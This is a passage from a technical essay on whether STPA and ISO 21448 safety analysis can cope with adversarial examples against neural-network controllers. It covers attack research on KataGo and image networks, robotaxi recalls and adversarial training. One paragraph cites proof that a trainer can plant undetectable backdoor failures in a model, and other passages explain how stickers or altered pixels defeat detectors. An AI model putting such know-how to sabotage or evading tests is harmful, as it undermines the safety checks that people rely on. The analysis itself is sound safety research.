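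Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. Go players could always have described a ring of stones, but they had no reason to suspect that it mattered. The description still doesn't predict exactly when KataGo will lose, since it won some of the games in which the attacker tried the strategy. Nor has the description led to a lasting fix, since a retrained attacker beat versions of KataGo that had been trained on such positions.

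Go is also an easier case than camera images. An attacker can only make legal moves, so any two positions differ by at least one visible stone or in their history of play. The claim that people can't tell the inputs apart therefore never applied to Go.

### Turning failures into rules

Several research groups have tried to generate descriptions of failures automatically from examples. This is easiest in a simulator, where every scene has named settings, such as the distance to the next car or the angle of the light. A rule about these settings is already in terms an analyst can use.

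Real photographs don't come with such settings. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) presents a workaround called SEDE for networks that engineers have trained partly on simulated images and then tested on real ones. SEDE takes the real images on which the network failed and uses the simulator to generate many related images, including some that the network handles correctly. It then finds conditions on the simulator's settings that separate the failures from the successes. For a network that interprets human postures, one such condition might be "head turned more than 40 degrees, with light from the left". Without SEDE, engineers have to look through the failures and guess what they have in common. But the method can express only causes for which the simulator has a setting.

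The form of the rules affects whether people can use them. A decision tree sorts cases by checking one setting after another and may repeat the same checks on several branches. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) compared trees with separately learned rules and found that the trees produced 40% more rules, with 10% more conditions. It recommends the separately learned rules because they are shorter and easier to read.

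*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports how well such models pick out failures of Apollo, a widely used driving system. The researchers varied the traffic around a simulated car and recorded which interactions led to a failure. For each scenario, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognize the dangerous interactions. It recognized between 64% and 86% of them in every scenario but one, where it recognized 31%. But only 12% to 41% of the interactions it marked as dangerous led to a failure.

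If 40 of 1,000 interactions lead to a failure, a model in the middle of these ranges might recognize 30 of them and miss ten, while also marking 90 harmless interactions as dangerous. Testers would find it useful because it reduces 1,000 cases to 120 and keeps most of the failures, but it would be incomplete and too broad as a list of unsafe contexts. The forest is also hard to read, although the researchers extracted some simple conditions from it. Since they trained a separate model for each scenario, these scores don't show that a condition from one scenario would hold in another.

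Some of the conditions were surprising. In one scenario, failures occurred when the other vehicle was more than 150 metres away and more than 20 minutes from a collision with the car. Apollo was generally good at avoiding other vehicles, but its path could oscillate until the car left its lane and hit a wall, a pole or a bench. An analyst who considered only the danger from other traffic would probably not have chosen the right variables.

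Other failures depend on the order of events. *Dynasto* (2026) records each simulated failure as a sequence of events, such as another car cutting in and then braking, and groups failures with similar sequences. This gives the tester a short account of what happened in each group instead of a set of thresholds. Such accounts fit the STPA category for actions that come too early, too late or in the wrong order.

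### Descriptions from language models

When researchers have photographs but no simulator, they look for error slices, which are sets of pictures that share a description and on which a model does unusually badly. The women in hats in Gannamaneni and colleagues' test are an example. Earlier methods grouped the failures first and then looked for words that fitted each group. *HiBug2* (2025) instead generates a list of visual attributes first and then looks for combinations with a high error rate.

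The method found about 500 error slices for CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. It also predicted slices missing from the available data, and the tested models' performance fell by up to 64.6% on them. This is stronger evidence than a rule fitted to known failures, because the descriptions came before the images. But 64.6% is the largest drop, so a typical prediction may have been much less accurate.

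Newer methods rely more on language models. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes descriptions of possible failures, using general knowledge and descriptions of parts of the images. A second model, which handles both images and text, then checks each proposal against particular regions of the images. Checking regions is useful for detectors because a detector may miss one pedestrian and find another in the same image. The project also includes a set of real detector failures with slices marked by experts, so researchers can compare automatic descriptions with human ones.

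A fixed set of test pictures limits how well failures can be described. *FailureAtlas* (2025) points out that some combinations of attributes hardly appear in such a set, which makes it difficult to isolate the attribute that causes the failures. If most pictures of people in hats were also taken outdoors, it would be hard to tell whether the hat or the sunlight was responsible. *FailureAtlas* tests models that generate pictures from text, so it can create new prompts and search for the smallest set of attributes that still causes a failure.

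None of these methods is likely to help much with tiny adversarial changes, because they search among attributes that have names, and a language model can't propose the right name for a pattern that has none. Error slices can also leave many ordinary errors unexplained, as the hat slice did in Gannamaneni and colleagues' test.

### Faults that companies described after an incident

Engineers can write down many dangerous conditions before anything goes wrong. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists such conditions for the emergency brake of a small robot vehicle that detects obstacles with laser scanners. The list draws on a classification of conditions in ISO 21448 and a British standard. In heavy fog with visibility below 200 metres, the scanners might register the fog as an obstacle and make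 the robot brake unnecessarily. When snow falls at more than 5 millimetres an hour and visibility is below 500 metres, the robot might not detect a real obstacle in time.

Analysts would thus obviously consider poor visibility. Nevertheless, Zoox, a driverless taxi company owned by Amazon, had to recall the software of all 105 of its taxis in July 2026 because of an incident involving smoke. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), its filing with the US road safety regulator, on 20 June an empty taxi came upon a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no traffic cones around it. The taxi drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out with guidance from a remote employee, and nobody was hurt.

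Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind. It released new software on 15 July. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), the regulator's letter acknowledging the recall, describes the danger as entering an area of low visibility, particularly an active emergency scene. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the country's top road safety official had warned the week before of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services.

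The filing describes the update as an improvement to an existing ability to detect smoke, so Zoox had already considered smoke, but it had not known that detection would fail in that particular smoke. The published description doesn't identify which smoke is dangerous either. It lists only that the software may fail to detect heavy smoke "in certain situations", and the field for the cause is empty. In a context table, "heavy smoke" is therefore a mixed row. It can still serve as a conservative description, and Zoox used it in roughly this way when it strengthened its measures to keep taxis away from active fires before the new software was ready. Heavy smoke is rare enough on city streets that avoiding it should restrict normal driving very little.

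A single incident also fits many descriptions. The heavy smoke, the absence of cones, and the fire behind the smoke may each have mattered, and so may some detail of the camera images that nobody could name. Investigators will naturally settle on a condition that people can understand. Simulation or further incidents could show whether it is the right one. Zoox may know more than it has published.

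An earlier recall gives a much more exact description. In May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox taxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The taxi then began to move, but did not touch the person. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) specifies a vehicle that is stationary, about to set off or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, with somebody lying right next to it. An analyst could record each of these conditions as a variable. The description is still partly vague, because it limits the danger to "certain locations" beside the vehicle and to rare cases. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) is far less exact. It describes taxis that crossed lane lines unnecessarily "in certain circumstances" at or near intersections, which identifies the place but hardly anything about the cause.

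More incidents don't necessarily require a more complicated description. Waymo, another driverless taxi company, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June 2026 after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars failed to recognize freeway construction zones or closed ramps (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene*). An analyst could have written down either condition without seeing any failures.

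### Undiscovered failures and indescribable ones

People already had words for the ring of stones, the person lying beside the taxi and the closed ramp. An analyst who thought of them could have listed them in advance, but it took an automated search to show that the ring mattered. Better searches and incident records can reduce the number of failures that people have merely overlooked.

Researchers can produce as many failures as they like by making tiny changes to pixels, and they have the original picture, the altered one, and the exact difference between them. But more examples have not led to a description that people can apply to a new picture. Practice might help a little, since participants in one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments got better at matching static patterns to labels within eight attempts. However, Dujmović and colleagues' participants found nothing recognizable in similar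 patterns, and nobody has shown that people can learn to predict which ordinary-looking pictures will cause errors.

Failures like Apollo's or those in heavy smoke fall between these cases. People can describe them roughly, but the descriptions also cover many safe situations. The published figures don't show whether engineers can improve these descriptions by adding variables or whether the remaining failures depend on details that have no names.

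Deliberate sabotage can be harder still to uncover. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if unforgeable digital signatures exist, whoever trains a model could plant failures that no efficient test of its behaviour would find. A search may find failures that nobody planted, but that doesn't mean it has found them all. Wang and colleagues found the ring strategy only after they blocked the passing trick, and their results don't indicate how many other weaknesses a longer search would find.

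## Do adversarial examples defeat the list of unsafe control actions, or only the list of causes?

An engineer trained in STPA could accept all the research on adversarial examples and still keep the list of unsafe control actions. To write that list, an analyst identifies the situations in which an action would be dangerous, which depend on facts such as where a pedestrian is rather than on the pixels in an image. The argument against such lists assumes that the analyst needs an exact description of the inputs on which a controller acts unsafely, but STPA doesn't require one for listing unsafe control actions.

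### The true state and the controller's belief

Leveson and Thomas warn beginners that a context must be the actual state that makes an action unsafe, not what the controller believes that state to be. For the automatic brake, a normal take-off is a correct context because braking during take-off is dangerous whatever the reason. A false belief that the aircraft is landing is a possible cause of the braking, not a context, and analysts look for causes in the next step.

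For a car, the same rule gives "the emergency brake does not provide the brake command when a pedestrian is in the path". This applies whether the cause is fog, a broken camera, a sticker or an invisible change to every pixel. If an attacker invents a new way to hide pedestrians from the network, the analyst doesn't need to add another unsafe control action. Retraining the network doesn't change the sentence either, and the analyst can write it before the network exists. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting the analysis this early. They also tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a backup system would probably prevent the accident, because STPA is a worst-case analysis.

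The list of unsafe control actions may still have gaps. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but there is no such proof for contexts. Analysts could forget cyclists or miss a hazard that nobody has thought of. Adversarial examples don't make those omissions any more likely.

### One pedestrian, two frames

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 15²/(2 × 8), or about 14 metres, to stop. Allowing for a short delay, the analyst decides that the car must brake for any pedestrian in its path within 20 metres. A learned controller handles ordinary camera frames correctly, but an attacker finds a tiny change to each frame that reverses the controller's decision.

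| Pedestrian in the path within 20 m? | Hazardous not to brake? | Hazardous to brake hard? | Action on the ordinary frame | Action on the altered frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Brakes | Does not brake |
| No | No | Yes, a vehicle behind may hit the car | Does not brake | Brakes hard |

The answers about hazards follow from the car's speed, its brakes and the traffic, so they would be the same for a human driver. The two columns of actions describe what one trained network does, and the attack affects only the second.

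The unsafe inputs depend on both kinds of information. Let π(x) be the controller's action on input x, counting "does not brake" as an action, and let d(x) again be the row of the table that fits the scene. Let Haz be the set of pairs of actions and rows that the table marks as hazardous. Then

U = {x : (π(x), d(x)) ∈ Haz}.

In this example Haz has only two members, which anyone can read, while π may depend on millions of trained numbers. If the table has the right variables, all the difficulty of describing U comes from π. Adversarial examples then leave the list of hazardous contexts intact and defeat only the prediction of when this controller will act wrongly in them.

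The list is useful even without that prediction. Test engineers can use it to decide which errors matter, since missing a pedestrian is dangerous and missing a roadside litter bin usually isn't. But it is less useful for a learned controller than for conventional software. A programmer can turn "must brake when a pedestrian is in the path" into a rule and inspect the code for it. A trained network has no corresponding line of code to inspect, so engineers can state the requirement but can't predict when the network will violate it.

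### Causes without an explanation

For the loss scenarios in the next step, Leveson and Thomas list four ways a process model can become false. The controller may receive incorrect feedback, misinterpret or ignore correct feedback, receive feedback too late or not at all, or need feedback that the design doesn't provide.

Attacks fit into this list. If someone puts a sticker on a real object, the camera delivers an accurate picture and the network misinterprets it. If someone alters the image data on its way from the camera, the network receives incorrect feedback. When an analysis includes security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could inject, falsify or block the feedback. STPA can therefore cover deliberate attacks, which ISO 21448 leaves to other standards.

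But a scenario also has to lead to a remedy. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brake fails to act after landing because its process model shows that the aircraft has already stopped. This can happen when the wheel-speed signal drops briefly to zero while the anti-skid system is working. Engineers who read this know what to change. For instance, they could make the software ignore very short zero readings. In another example, the touchdown signal doesn't arrive, and Leveson and Thomas treat the scenario as unfinished until they have listed possible reasons, such as a failed wheel-speed sensor. They insist on an explanation wherever a scenario involves inadequate feedback, because engineers can't prevent the problem without knowing why it occurs. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, says that even when a controller has the correct feedback, identifying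 the false process model is "usually not enough", and the analysts must find out why it arises.

For the altered frame, an analyst could write "the network misses the pedestrian because it relies on patterns that people cannot see". This may be true, but it applies equally to the ordinary frame, which the network got right. The analyst could instead list the exact change to each of the 150,528 pixel values, but that would explain the failure on this frame and help with hardly any others.

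This also undermines the usual way of working through a list of causes, in which engineers cross off each cause, such as the false zero readings, once they have dealt with it. If they retrain the network on the altered frame with the correct label, an attacker can still search for another frame nearby. The list therefore has no practical end, and most of its entries would have no name.

### Four classes of scenario

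Thomas's newer method for writing scenarios depends less on knowing every cause. Analysts used to start from an unsafe control action and search backwards for whatever might explain it. They now begin with four broad classes. For an emergency brake that should act but doesn't, these are:

- **Class 1:** the feedback correctly shows a pedestrian in the path, but the controller does not give the brake command.
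- **Class 2:** a pedestrian is in the path, but the feedback does not adequately show this.
- **Class 3:** the controller gives the command, but the brakes do not receive it.
- **Class 4:** the brakes receive the command, but the car does not slow down.

Thomas suggests that this structure could allow a mathematical proof that the scenarios cover everything, but doesn't give one. For the four classes, the argument is short. If the car doesn't slow down, either the brakes received the command or they didn't. If they didn't, either the controller gave the command or it didn't. If the controller didn't give it, either the feedback showed the pedestrian or it didn't. These cases are the four classes, so no pattern of pixels can fall outside all of them. Stickers belong in Class 1, if a picture counts as correct when a person could recognize the pedestrian in it, and tampering with the image data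 will usually belong in Class 2.

The order of work also helps, because the team looks for solutions as soon as it has written the broad scenarios. In an earlier tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) tells analysts to add detail only if they haven't found a solution at this stage. For the Mars Polar Lander, the broad scenarios already suggest a mechanical lock that keeps the engines from shutting down before landing, or a radar altimeter as a second source of information. Analysts can think of either one without knowing that the legs vibrate when they unfold. The equivalent for a car might be a radar that can trigger the brakes without the camera network. A team that finds such a solution may never have to explain why the network misses a pedestrian.

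If the team doesn't find one, it has to refine the Class 1 scenario. For this, Thomas provides a general model of a controller with six things to examine: its responsibilities, its control algorithm, its process model, how it interprets inputs, its current mode, and any other inputs it receives. Asking people who know the system is quicker. In one real project, they named several causes in under 15 minutes. The people who trained an image network can't name the causes of its individual errors. The refinement is supposed to stop once the team has identified which inputs would cause the unsafe control action. For a learned controller, those inputs are the set U, which nobody can describe.

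The classes therefore guarantee that every failure has a place in the analysis, but not that anyone will find it. Thomas reports that over eight years of trials in nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and software, the method found previously overlooked critical scenarios in every application. Some were catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. These results are encouraging, but they can't show what the method missed. Thomas also notes that the method has more rules than the old one and takes longer to teach.

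### Looking for causes in the training

Another response is to look for the causes somewhere else. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with trained models. Nearly all analysed only the finished system in operation, and according to the survey's table, just two also covered its development. All 31 treated the trained model as a single block with no internal parts to analyse.

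Qi and colleagues propose an extension called DeepSTPA that fills both gaps. It adds control loops for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. In these loops, the developers are controllers, and their design decisions are control actions that can be unsafe. DeepSTPA also treats each layer of the model as a part with its own function.

The test case was an emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results. At the development stage, the analysis found that developers might design an incomplete reward, for example by forgetting secondary goals, or choose the wrong training settings. Inside the model, it identified a layer that processes the picture too coarsely and loses information, and a gap between the model's estimate of the best achievable reward and the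 true value. The proposed remedies include more varied training data and additional rewards to guide learning.

People can name and remove these causes one by one. Most of the surveyed analyses could not have found the ones that arise during development. But all of them are design faults, which are present whatever the camera sees. They may explain why a network makes many errors, but not why it misses a pedestrian in one frame and detects the same pedestrian in the next.

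Some of the entries also break the handbook's rules. "The component does not provide the correct action signal" has no context, so a reader can't tell when the brake should have acted. The coarse layer is a cause of unsafe control actions and would normally appear in a loss scenario. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes and ordinary STPA as only partial, though DeepSTPA takes more time and is more difficult. The rating is their own judgement on one published case, and they give no count of real failures that either method predicted.

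### Patterns of error instead of triggers

Czarnecki and Kuwajima take a different approach, which doesn't require explaining a network's errors. Their error model, STEAM, describes series of errors over time, because a single missed detection is usually harmless. Their method, MoSAFE, identifies which series are dangerous. It starts with dangerous behaviour of the whole car and works backwards through the planner and the tracker, identifying at each stage the input errors that could have produced that behaviour. It stops at the output of the trained detector.

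In the main example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, to stop 5 metres short. Whenever the detector misses the vehicle, the planner stops braking and may accelerate. The question is how much missed braking the car can make up for by braking harder afterwards, at up to 8 metres per second squared.

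With these figures, an interruption does the most harm if it starts when the car has slowed to about 2.5 metres per second and is 8.2 metres from the other vehicle. If the car then accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for 1.97 seconds, it covers 6.9 metres and reaches 4.5 metres per second. Full braking takes up the remaining 1.3 metres, so the car just touches the other vehicle. Interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds can't cause a collision, however they are spread over the approach. At ten frames a second, the car is safe if the detector misses the other vehicle in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames.

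"At least 19 missed frames out of 150" is a conservative description, because it includes every dangerous series and many harmless ones. Because it describes errors in the network's output rather than the inputs that cause them, an analyst can read it, and it applies whether the misses come from fog, the vehicle's colour or an invisible change to the pixels.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked this kind of prediction against real driving software in a detailed simulator. For this car and a shorter approach, their model predicted that up to 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe, including nine that the tracker would bridge. In 100 simulated runs for each number of missed frames, the car had no collisions at 23, collided in 17% of runs at 24, and collided in every run at 27. The prediction was conservative, mainly because they assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could during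 the interruption.

Engineers still have to show that the detector rarely misses 24 or more of the 56 frames in this approach. Czarnecki and Kuwajima would group the driving conditions by weather, road and type of vehicle, and measure how often this happens in each group. If it happens too often, engineers can improve the detector, make the later stages more tolerant of misses or exclude the condition from the operational design domain.

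An attacker can defeat this part of the method. If a detector had an independent 10% chance of missing each frame, it would miss 24 or more of 56 frames on fewer than one approach in a billion. A sticker that works throughout the approach could cause that many misses every time. Leveson and Thomas reject failure probabilities for software because software errors don't occur at random. Czarnecki and Kuwajima answer that the detector's faults are systematic but its inputs vary randomly, so a failure rate makes sense. That is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but not when an attacker chooses the inputs.

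### Methods that have to predict triggers

Under ISO 21448, engineers identify triggering conditions. Adversarial examples are a bigger problem for this approach than for STPA's list of unsafe control actions, because triggering conditions depend on how the network reacts to its inputs. Engineers can list fog or heavy snow in advance, but not a pattern that has no name, and they can't know how many such patterns are missing.

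Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that finding the triggering conditions may be neither feasible nor necessary for safety. A detector may miss an object because of its surroundings, or because of noise or a general appearance that "cannot be easily specified or described in words". To prove that one condition was responsible, engineers would need a second picture in which only that condition had changed, and they often can't produce one. In MoSAFE, a list of known triggers still helps engineers choose how to group the test data, but the safety argument doesn't require the list to be complete.

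Trained models do not cause all the gaps in such lists. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) separates the uncertainty of open traffic from the risks specific to trained models. Nobody can foresee every situation on the road, even for a car with only hand-written rules. Trained models add, among other things, the risk that a slight change in the input can greatly change the output, which Nolte and colleagues call the main challenge in assuring how a model's outputs relate to its inputs.

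They also point out a gap in ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It assumes that engineers have already analysed the safety of the whole system and set requirements for it, but doesn't explain how to connect those requirements to the performance of a trained model. Engineers can use STPA to analyse the whole system. Hazardous error patterns are one way to connect the requirements to the model's performance, as long as the system has a detector whose errors engineers can count.

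### Controllers without a readable process model

Some learned controllers have no such detector. An end-to-end controller turns camera images directly into steering and braking. The signals between its internal stages are lists of numbers without agreed meanings, so it is hard to tell whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them but misjudged the distance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that their backward reasoning doesn't work for systems that consist mainly of neural networks. Additional software can decode only some of the internal signals into readable information.

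An end-to-end design removes another part of the causal analysis but leaves the list of unsafe control actions unchanged. Failing to brake for a pedestrian is dangerous however the controller is built. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's analysis of the whole car also applies to any design, so the limit of 1.97 seconds of interrupted braking would hold for an end-to-end controller with the same driving policy. Engineers could still count the interruptions in tests, but they couldn't trace them to an intermediate error.

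Thomas's classes similarly remain usable, because an analyst can still distinguish a controller that had an accurate picture of the situation from one that didn't. But the six-part model of the controller is of little use if the controller's responsibilities, process model and control algorithm are all mixed together in the same trained weights.

### Hazards that need more than a few variables

The defence of STPA assumes that analysts can state the hazardous contexts themselves. In *STPD*, Harel (2026) disputes this for reasons unrelated to adversarial examples. Harel argues that STPA relies on engineers to identify most of the hazardous scenarios during design, and that this is no longer realistic when conditions keep changing, trained components change their behaviour, and people and machines interpret the same situation differently. The number of possible states also grows exponentially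 with the number of variables, so thirty variables with two values each give more than a billion combinations.

One of Harel's examples is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Replacing the battery in a GPS unit reset it, so it gave its own position when its user expected the target's. No component had broken, but the unit was not in the mode the mission required.

The criticism is only partly convincing. Analysts rarely need all thirty variables for one control action, and the steam valve decision in the nuclear plant needed four. The Kandahar accident is easy to describe now, so it is evidence that people overlook contexts, not that they can't describe them. Retraining a component changes its failures, but the situations in which those failures are dangerous mostly stay the same.

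Harel proposes that designers define a limited number of operating scenarios and that the system check during operation whether all its parts are following the same one. If it can't determine which scenario applies, it should switch to a safe mode. This would have helped with the GPS unit, but it would help less if several parts of a car relied on the same camera network, because the network's error could lead all of them to treat the road as clear when it wasn't.

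The criticism is stronger for controllers with a very wide range of actions. A car's brake has one command, and a few facts about the road determine whether it is safe. A computer-use agent can run any command that the computer accepts. "The agent deletes a file that the user still needs" is a correct unsafe control action, and it refers to the true state of the world. But whether the user still needs the file may depend on plans that the user has never written down. Analysts would also need similar sentences for changing passwords, sending messages and thousands of other actions. They could combine these into "the agent makes a harmful change that the user did not want", which covers everything but gives engineers hardly any more guidance than the hazard itself. For such a controller, a useful list of unsafe control actions is hard to write even without adversarial examples.

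## Does robust training remove the problem?

Engineers who can't describe a network's unsafe inputs may still be able to remove them. Retraining on a single altered frame leaves other harmful frames nearby, but engineers can search for the worst alteration of every picture throughout training and train the network on those. If this worked perfectly, no frame would have a harmful neighbour that looks the same, and the argument about mixed rows would lose its main examples.

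### Training on the worst case

This is adversarial training, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* formulated it. Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal numbers θ to reduce its average error on the training pictures. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst errors within a budget:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the change to the picture and L the error of the network f_θ. E is the average over the training data. The attacker solves the inner problem and the engineers solve the outer one. The engineers must choose the budget ε and the distance measure in advance, and these choices determine which changes the network learns to ignore.

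One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of pictures with their correct labels.
2. For each picture, run projected gradient descent against the current network to find a change within the budget that makes the error as large as possible.
3. Measure the network's error on the altered pictures, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce that error, then go on to the next batch.

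The altered pictures soon go out of date, because the network changes after every step.

In the simple doorway model, the worst change within a budget of 1/255 took a passenger's score from 3 to −2.9. That raises a common measure of error, log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s, from 0.05 to 2.95. Every nonzero weight adds to the possible shift, so robust training favours a model that relies on fewer pixels. If only 5,000 of the 150,528 weights remained, the attacker could lower the score by only 0.2. But the model would lose any useful information in the other pixels, and might make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

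Searching for the worst change takes a lot of computation in a deep network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten steps of projected gradient descent, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The paper's best network for the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures also needed about 300 million artificial training pictures.

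### Current robust accuracies

Researchers compare robust networks on a public ranking called RobustBench, which tests them with a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 networks on the ranking with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network for each collection of pictures.

| Pictures | Budget (greatest change to any value) | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary network on unaltered pictures |
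|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been steady but slow. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report accuracy under attack of 43% and 60% for two networks from 2020 and 71% for one from 2023. The newest networks on the ranking date from 2024. These figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack might find errors that the standard attacks missed.

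Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that got 94.8% of unaltered pictures right but had a robust accuracy of 0%, so every picture it got right had a wrongly classified neighbour within the budget. For the best robust network, about a fifth of the pictures it gets right have such a neighbour. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't give an analyst any unmixed rows. If the emergency brake with eight rows and a million images per row improved as much, each row would still contain about 200,000 images that an attacker could turn into failures.

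Robust networks also make more errors when nobody attacks them. Bunzel found that on ImageNet, they are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks with the same architecture. For a car that is rarely attacked, those extra errors could do more harm than the training prevents.

### Attacked pictures that also mislead people

To find out whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on between 5 million and 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality. The curves they fitted to the results level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Even reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips available at the time.

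To find out why the curves level off below 100%, the research team examined the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, that its best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The people got about 64% of them right on average. If they had also got all the other pictures right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.5%, close to the limit predicted from the curves.

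The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least one of the four raters was confident of the original label or at least two chose it. The other 727 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognizable object of the wrong class.

In these cases the boundary has become easier to describe as well as smaller. The argument about mixed rows assumes that people would describe the original and altered pictures in the same way. That assumption fails if the altered picture now looks like a deer, or like nothing in particular. An analyst could write "people can't agree on what the frame shows" as a condition to avoid, and test engineers could apply it. The change may be because an attacker has to alter something people can see once a network ignores faint patterns.

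Three raters from the research team could still recognize the original object in 72% of the 2,629 remaining failures. The other 28% were invalid pictures, including the roughly 11% of all failures in which people and the network made the same mistake. The network had already got about 630 of the 2,629 wrong before any attack. Three raters are a small sample, and pictures 32 pixels wide are easier to spoil than frames from a car's camera.

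Other experiments found larger differences between robust networks and people. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a particular class, such as a cat. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. In a few classes with the lowest estimates, the adjusted noise turned into recognizable horses, dogs and deer. In nearly all the others it still looked like noise, so no description of a cat would cover most of the images these networks classify as cats.

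In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a program that generates images of objects to search for pictures that two robust ImageNet networks would confidently place in different classes, such as "race car" and "garbage truck". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer at least 85% of the time, but each of the four networks' choices matched people's only 49% to 51% of the time.

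The average of those four figures had to be 50%, since the two networks always disagreed and a person could side with only one of them. The individual figures could have differed, but none was clearly higher than the others. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to create the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were no closer to human judgement. The pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so adversarial training had given the networks no guidance about them.

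### Changes outside the trained budget

A network often loses its robustness when perturbations slightly exceed the budget, or maximum size, it was trained for. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 gives very little protection at 0.4. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained for one budget became much less accurate at others. It proposes a single network that takes the expected attack strength as an extra input, and reports that this network is more robust even when the expected strength is wrong.

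The distance measure also matters, and *Auto-ART* (2026) recommends testing each network with several, because a test with only one can hide its worst failures. Some changes, such as compression or a pattern of stripes, can't be described by any simple distance measure. According to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), training on one kind of change can make a network more or less resistant to others. Training on Gabor noise, which consists of wavy stripes, increased resistance to many other changes, while training on JPEG compression reduced it the most.

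Engineers can add compression, stripes and fog to the training data because they have names for them. For changes that have no names, they use a numerical limit on the size of the change. This limit is a poor substitute for a description because, although "within 8/255 of an ordinary picture" is exact, an analyst would again need the ordinary picture to check it.

Robust networks may even help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 36 networks and found that altered pictures designed on adversarially trained networks fooled other networks more often than those designed on ordinary ones. An attacker without access to a car's software could design the pictures on a robust network instead.

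### Ignoring changes that people see

If the perturbation budget is too large, robust training makes a network insensitive to changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues call the result an invariance adversarial example, a slightly changed picture that people label differently from the original but the network gives the same label. In their example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and an overly insensitive network still classifies it as a 3.

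One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within a budget of 0.4, trying to turn each into a different digit. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the human raters agreed on a new label. The researchers then tested a network with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change within that budget could alter its correct answer. On the hand-edited digits, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the budget included changes that turned one digit into another.

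Adversarial training had a similar effect. A program altered more images of digits, within a perturbation limit of 0.3, and people read some of the altered images as a different digit. An ordinary network's labels matched people's on 33% of these, and an adversarially trained network's matched on none.

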